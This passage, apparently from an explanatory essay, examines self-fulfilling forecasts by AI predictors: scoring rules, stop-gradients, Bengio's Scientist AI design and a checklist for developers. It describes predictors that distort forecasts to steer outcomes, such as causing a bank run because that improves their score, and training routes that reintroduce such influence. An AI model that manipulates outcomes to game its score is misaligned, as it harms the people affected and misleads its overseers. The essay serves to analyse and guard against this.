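| Ignores its influence, starts above 60% | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Counts its influence | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

This predictor does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though nobody told it to ruin the bank. The announcement makes a run so likely that the outcome is easier to predict than it would be after any honest forecast. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, the best forecast is about a 97% chance of a run, and a run follows about 94% of the time.

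Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. For each such rule, they construct a world where only one forecast would come true but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when outcomes respond weakly to forecasts. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never both scores best and comes true.

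They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the best-scoring forecast misses by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the biased coin example, the strength was 0.3 and the best-scoring forecast was 75%, so the limit is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. The forecast missed the actual rate of 67.5% by exactly that amount.

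In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average error was about as large as putting one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. These were toy models with linear responses, so they give only a rough idea of the size of errors in practice.

A better scoring rule can bring the error for yes-or-no questions below any chosen limit, but only if the penalty for a mistake of a given size varies enormously across the probability scale. A human forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that produces nearly honest forecasts still rewards some of them more than others. If several forecasts for a yes-or-no question would come true, the highest or the lowest always gets the best score.

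A predictor that treats the world as given has no such reason to prefer one outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues explain the difference with a two-player game. The first player makes a forecast and scores well if it matches a target. The second player sets the target and scores well if it matches the real probability of the outcome once that forecast is made. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, so the forecast, the target and the real probability are all equal. These equilibria are exactly the performatively stable forecasts.

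In the bank example, suppose both players have chosen 90%. If the forecaster moves to 100% while the target stays at 90%, her expected error rises from 0.09 to 0.10, so she doesn't move. Now suppose she moves first, knowing the other player will adjust. Moving to 100% then shifts the target to 94.6% and cuts her expected error to 0.054. This order of play leads to performatively optimal forecasts instead of stable ones.

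### Blocking influence during training

Developers can build the distinction into training. Most modern predictors learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in the forecast would change the error and adjusts the predictor in whichever direction lowers it. For a forecast p that leads to a real probability r(p), the average squared error is p² − 2p·r(p) + r(p). Its slope has two parts:

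slope of the error = 2(p − r(p)) + r′(p)(1 − 2p),

where r′(p) is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The part before the plus sign pushes the forecast towards the real probability. The part after it rewards the predictor for moving the outcome somewhere more predictable.

In the bank example, the accuracy part is zero at a forecast of 90% because that forecast is correct. The influence part is 0.64 × (−0.8), or about −0.51, so raising the forecast would reduce the error. A developer who uses the whole slope will therefore train the predictor away from a correct forecast, while one who deletes the influence part will leave it at 90%. Programmers call this deletion a stop-gradient, and standard machine-learning software has a command for it.

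Often the developer doesn't need the stop-gradient command. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, note that a model trained on historical data gains nothing from influence, because its forecasts cannot change the past. The same is true of a model trained on new outcomes if the developer treats each outcome as a fixed number when calculating the gradient.

They offer two reasons to prefer such a predictor among those that can influence the world. First, it reports its actual estimates, which gives people better information. Second, training does not pick the outcome to improve the predictor's score, so the result depends on accidents such as the starting forecast. The stability guarantee that Farina and Perdomo proved also holds where people respond to the whole history of models and not just the latest one, as listeners' tastes may respond to years of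 recommendations from a music service.

Deleting the influence term during training does not guarantee that it stays deleted. Treutlein and Hudson describe several ways it can return:

- The developer may use a form of trial-and-error learning that tries different forecasts and reinforces whichever scored best once the world had reacted.
- The developer may run an automated search over training settings and keep those with the lowest total error in live use. The search then favours settings that produce influential predictors, even if every individual training run blocks influence.
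- A model may learn an aim that fits the training examples but leads it to behave differently on new questions.

So showing that a predictor has no incentive to influence the world requires examining everything the developer did to produce it, not just a single line of code.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a safety strategy based on this separation. Its core is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. For example, it might forecast what a liar will do without lying itself.

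LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has since developed the argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the Predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its forecasts. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward, rank or select a version for the effects of using it. They would not even choose between saved copies by comparing their errors in live use, which closes one of the gaps that Treutlein and Hudson identified.

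The data would also separate facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the website stated it, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

They reply to the objection that a published forecast may change what it describes. The Predictor would learn to answer questions such as "if the system publishes 90%, how likely is a run?" A separate layer of code, the Scaffold, would look for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after allowing for its publication. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the town where no forecast of the beach crowd comes true, that would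 be 50%.

This reply gives up much of the claim that the system "just predicts". In the bank example, the Predictor would report that 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published, and the Scaffold would publish one of them under a rule that somebody wrote. The rule could favour 10% because bank runs do harm. That seems better than letting the starting forecast decide, but the system as a whole would not be neutral in values, and it would be fair to ask the people who wrote the rule to defend it.

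Bengio and colleagues add a Guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm much more likely than withholding it would. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 20% if the newspaper published nothing. Publishing a forecast of 90% would move the odds from 4 to 1 against a run to 9 to 1 in favour, a 36-fold increase, so a Guardrail that allowed the odds to no more than double would withhold the forecast. This could prevent real harm, but the protection comes from the Guardrail and works only if somebody has listed bank runs among the harms to check.

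The design's formal guarantee concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that gets harmful plans past the Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would need many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. They have not measured either number, and they have specified what the data-sorting process must achieve but have not built it.

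The guarantee's conditions exclude much of what can go wrong with a self-fulfilling forecast. It covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause, whereas one correct forecast could start a bank run. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors that affect one another. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the possibility that someone selects the training data to steer the forecasts. In the lending district, the choice of which years of data to include was enough to decide between 100 defaults and 900.

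A Predictor learns nothing from the effects of its own forecasts, but developers may add those effects to the training data for its successor, which creates a loop between versions. No single training run rewards influence, but the series of runs is a form of retraining, and retraining can end at 90%. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the successor would treat earlier forecasts as causes of the new data. It might then learn that a bank run followed because the newspaper had predicted one. Developers could test whether it would do so reliably.

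Others see the design as one part of a larger system. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. A Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system allows the patch only if the forecasts meet preset safety limits. The paper recommends combining this with independent verification and operational controls.

### Harm without a motive

The main objection to relying on stability is that removing a predictor's motive to cause harm does not limit how much harm it causes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the title of a 2019 post, *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*. The test for stability does not measure how good or bad the outcome is.

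Suppose two hostile countries each mobilise if they expect the other to attack, and both trust the same AI forecaster. A forecast of either a 2% or a 95% chance of war would prove accurate once both countries acted on it. Both forecasts are therefore stable, and would remain so if the war were ten times as deadly. The same developers, with the same code and good intentions, could have produced either one.

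In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the staff of a company that has built a general prediction machine argue about whether a machine designed only to predict accurately could end up producing self-fulfilling prophecies. The story illustrates how reassuring an account of the machine's purpose can sound to the people who built it, but it is a thought experiment and so isn't evidence of how likely such a machine is to do harm.

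One reply is that the machine may not treat itself as special. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) suggests that its model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic only as one more object that seems to make accurate predictions, which would give it no particular reason to exploit its own influence. But in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepts that a machine could produce self-fulfilling prophecies without recognising itself, if its model of the world includes extremely good predictors. Retraining also took the lending district to 90% with a model that had no concept of itself.

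A stronger reply is that reaching a bad outcome by accident is still better than selecting it for its predictability. Suppose each of 100 towns has one good and one bad outcome, either of which would come true if forecast. If the bad outcome is easier to predict in every town, a predictor that counts its influence will bring it about in all 100. One that ignores its influence and starts at random might do so in about 50. Ignoring influence is therefore a real advantage, especially for a very capable AI that might otherwise find ways of making people predictable that its developers had never thought of, such as keeping everyone at home.

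But the advantage disappears if the good outcome is easier to predict. The predictor that counts its influence would then avoid the bad outcome in every town, while the one that ignores its influence would still cause it in around 50. Ignoring influence protects people from a score that happens to reward harm, but it doesn't make harm rare. Some stable predictors even have the highest performative risk of any available predictor.

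Treutlein and Hudson accept most of this. They say a predictor that blocks influence could be safer if only one forecast would come true and its outcome is safe, or if several would and one picked at random would probably be safe. They also warn that searching for a forecast that comes true could have bad consequences, and conclude that the safest predictors predict only things they cannot influence. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly suggest using such a predictor only where a single forecast would come true and that forecast is desirable. This makes the vague claim that stability is safe testable, because a developer can try to find out whether a second such forecast exists.

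Developers can also try to remove the influence. One older idea is to ask an AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the bank example, the answer would be 20%. A regulator could use that figure in private, but it would no longer describe the bank's position once a newspaper had printed it. Where a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, another solution is to use conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues show that a suitable scoring method can then find predictors that are both correct and stable, though someone still has to make the decision well.

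### A checklist

A company that presents stability as a reason to trust its predictor should be able to answer yes to four questions:

- Has anyone tested whether training rewards influence? A tester can run the same training method in a small artificial world, such as the bank example. A predictor that ignores its influence should settle at 10% or 90%. If its forecast climbs to 100%, something in the process is rewarding influence.
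- Has anyone measured how much the forecasts change outcomes? A good calibration record is no substitute.
- Has anyone looked for other forecasts that would also come true? Retraining from several different starting points is a simple way to begin.
- Has someone with the power to change the outcome agreed to answer for it? This should be a named person or body, chosen before anything goes wrong.

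A company that can answer yes only about training can claim a narrow safety property, which is that the predictor will not steer people to improve its score. If the company adds that it is therefore not responsible for the outcomes, it is making a disclaimer.

| Question | Credit score | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Does training reward influence? | Check how the company chose between versions | Check whether training used live questions, and test it in an artificial world |
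| How large is the influence? | Vary interest rates slightly at random | Publish forecasts for a random half of questions |
| Would other forecasts come true? | Refit from different starting forecasts | Ask what would follow each possible forecast |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The lender, or a regulator if there are several lenders | The publisher or developer, by prior agreement |

Suppose a company sells one credit score to all ten banks in the lending district. It fits the score to past repayments and has never picked a version by trying it on live customers, so it passes the incentive test. The banks set the interest rates, so the company cannot measure the score's influence without their help. If the banks agree to vary their rates a little, they might find that raising the default forecast from 50% to 52% raises defaults by about 3 percentage points. Because defaults move further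 than the forecast, small differences in the forecast will grow under retraining. This result should prompt the company to try other starting forecasts, and it would then find that forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true.

If the company skips those steps and the district settles at 90%, the company can still truthfully say that its model ignores its own influence, even though 800 in every 1,000 borrowers default because of where the forecast started. Stability becomes useful if the company takes those steps and a regulator agrees to choose between the two outcomes, because retraining will then hold the default rate near the one the regulator chose. If nobody is in charge, retraining will also hold the district at 90% once it settles there.

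An AI forecaster is harder to assess, and assessing one is becoming more urgent because AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. As AI forecasts become more accurate, people have more reason to act on them, so their influence is likely to grow.

If a developer trains such a forecaster only on questions already settled, its answers cannot have changed the results, so training does not reward influence. Training on open questions could reward it if the method reinforces whichever forecasts scored best. Many forecasters are also built on general language models, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers commonly train those models on human approval, which rewards answers for their effect on people. The artificial bank would be an easy way to check what a particular forecaster has learned.

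How much a forecaster can gain from its influence also depends on how many other forecasters people listen to. In Treutlein and Hudson's simple model of a prediction market, the probability of the outcome depends on an average of all the traders' forecasts. If that probability moves by half a point for each point the average moves, then under squared error a trader with 1% of the weight has an incentive to misreport by at most a quarter of a percentage point, compared with up to 25 points for a sole forecaster. One bot among hundreds is a minor worry, but if most news sites and trading firms relied on the same forecasting model, it would be close to a sole forecaster.

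For routine questions, a publisher could measure the influence by releasing the AI's forecasts for a random half of a large set and keeping the rest private until the events were over. It would need about 1,600 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that publication raised the frequency of an event from 50% to 55%. This experiment is impossible for a single bank or a single war. The publisher could only ask the AI what would happen after each forecast it might give, and compare its answers with what people know about earlier cases.

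Naming someone to answer for the outcome may be the hardest part. If one newspaper publishes the forecast about the bank, its editor can take responsibility and decide whether to consult the regulator first. If thousands of apps repeat the same model's forecast within minutes, no editor controls whether depositors see it. Only the developer could have held the forecast back, and it would need to have agreed in advance when to do so.
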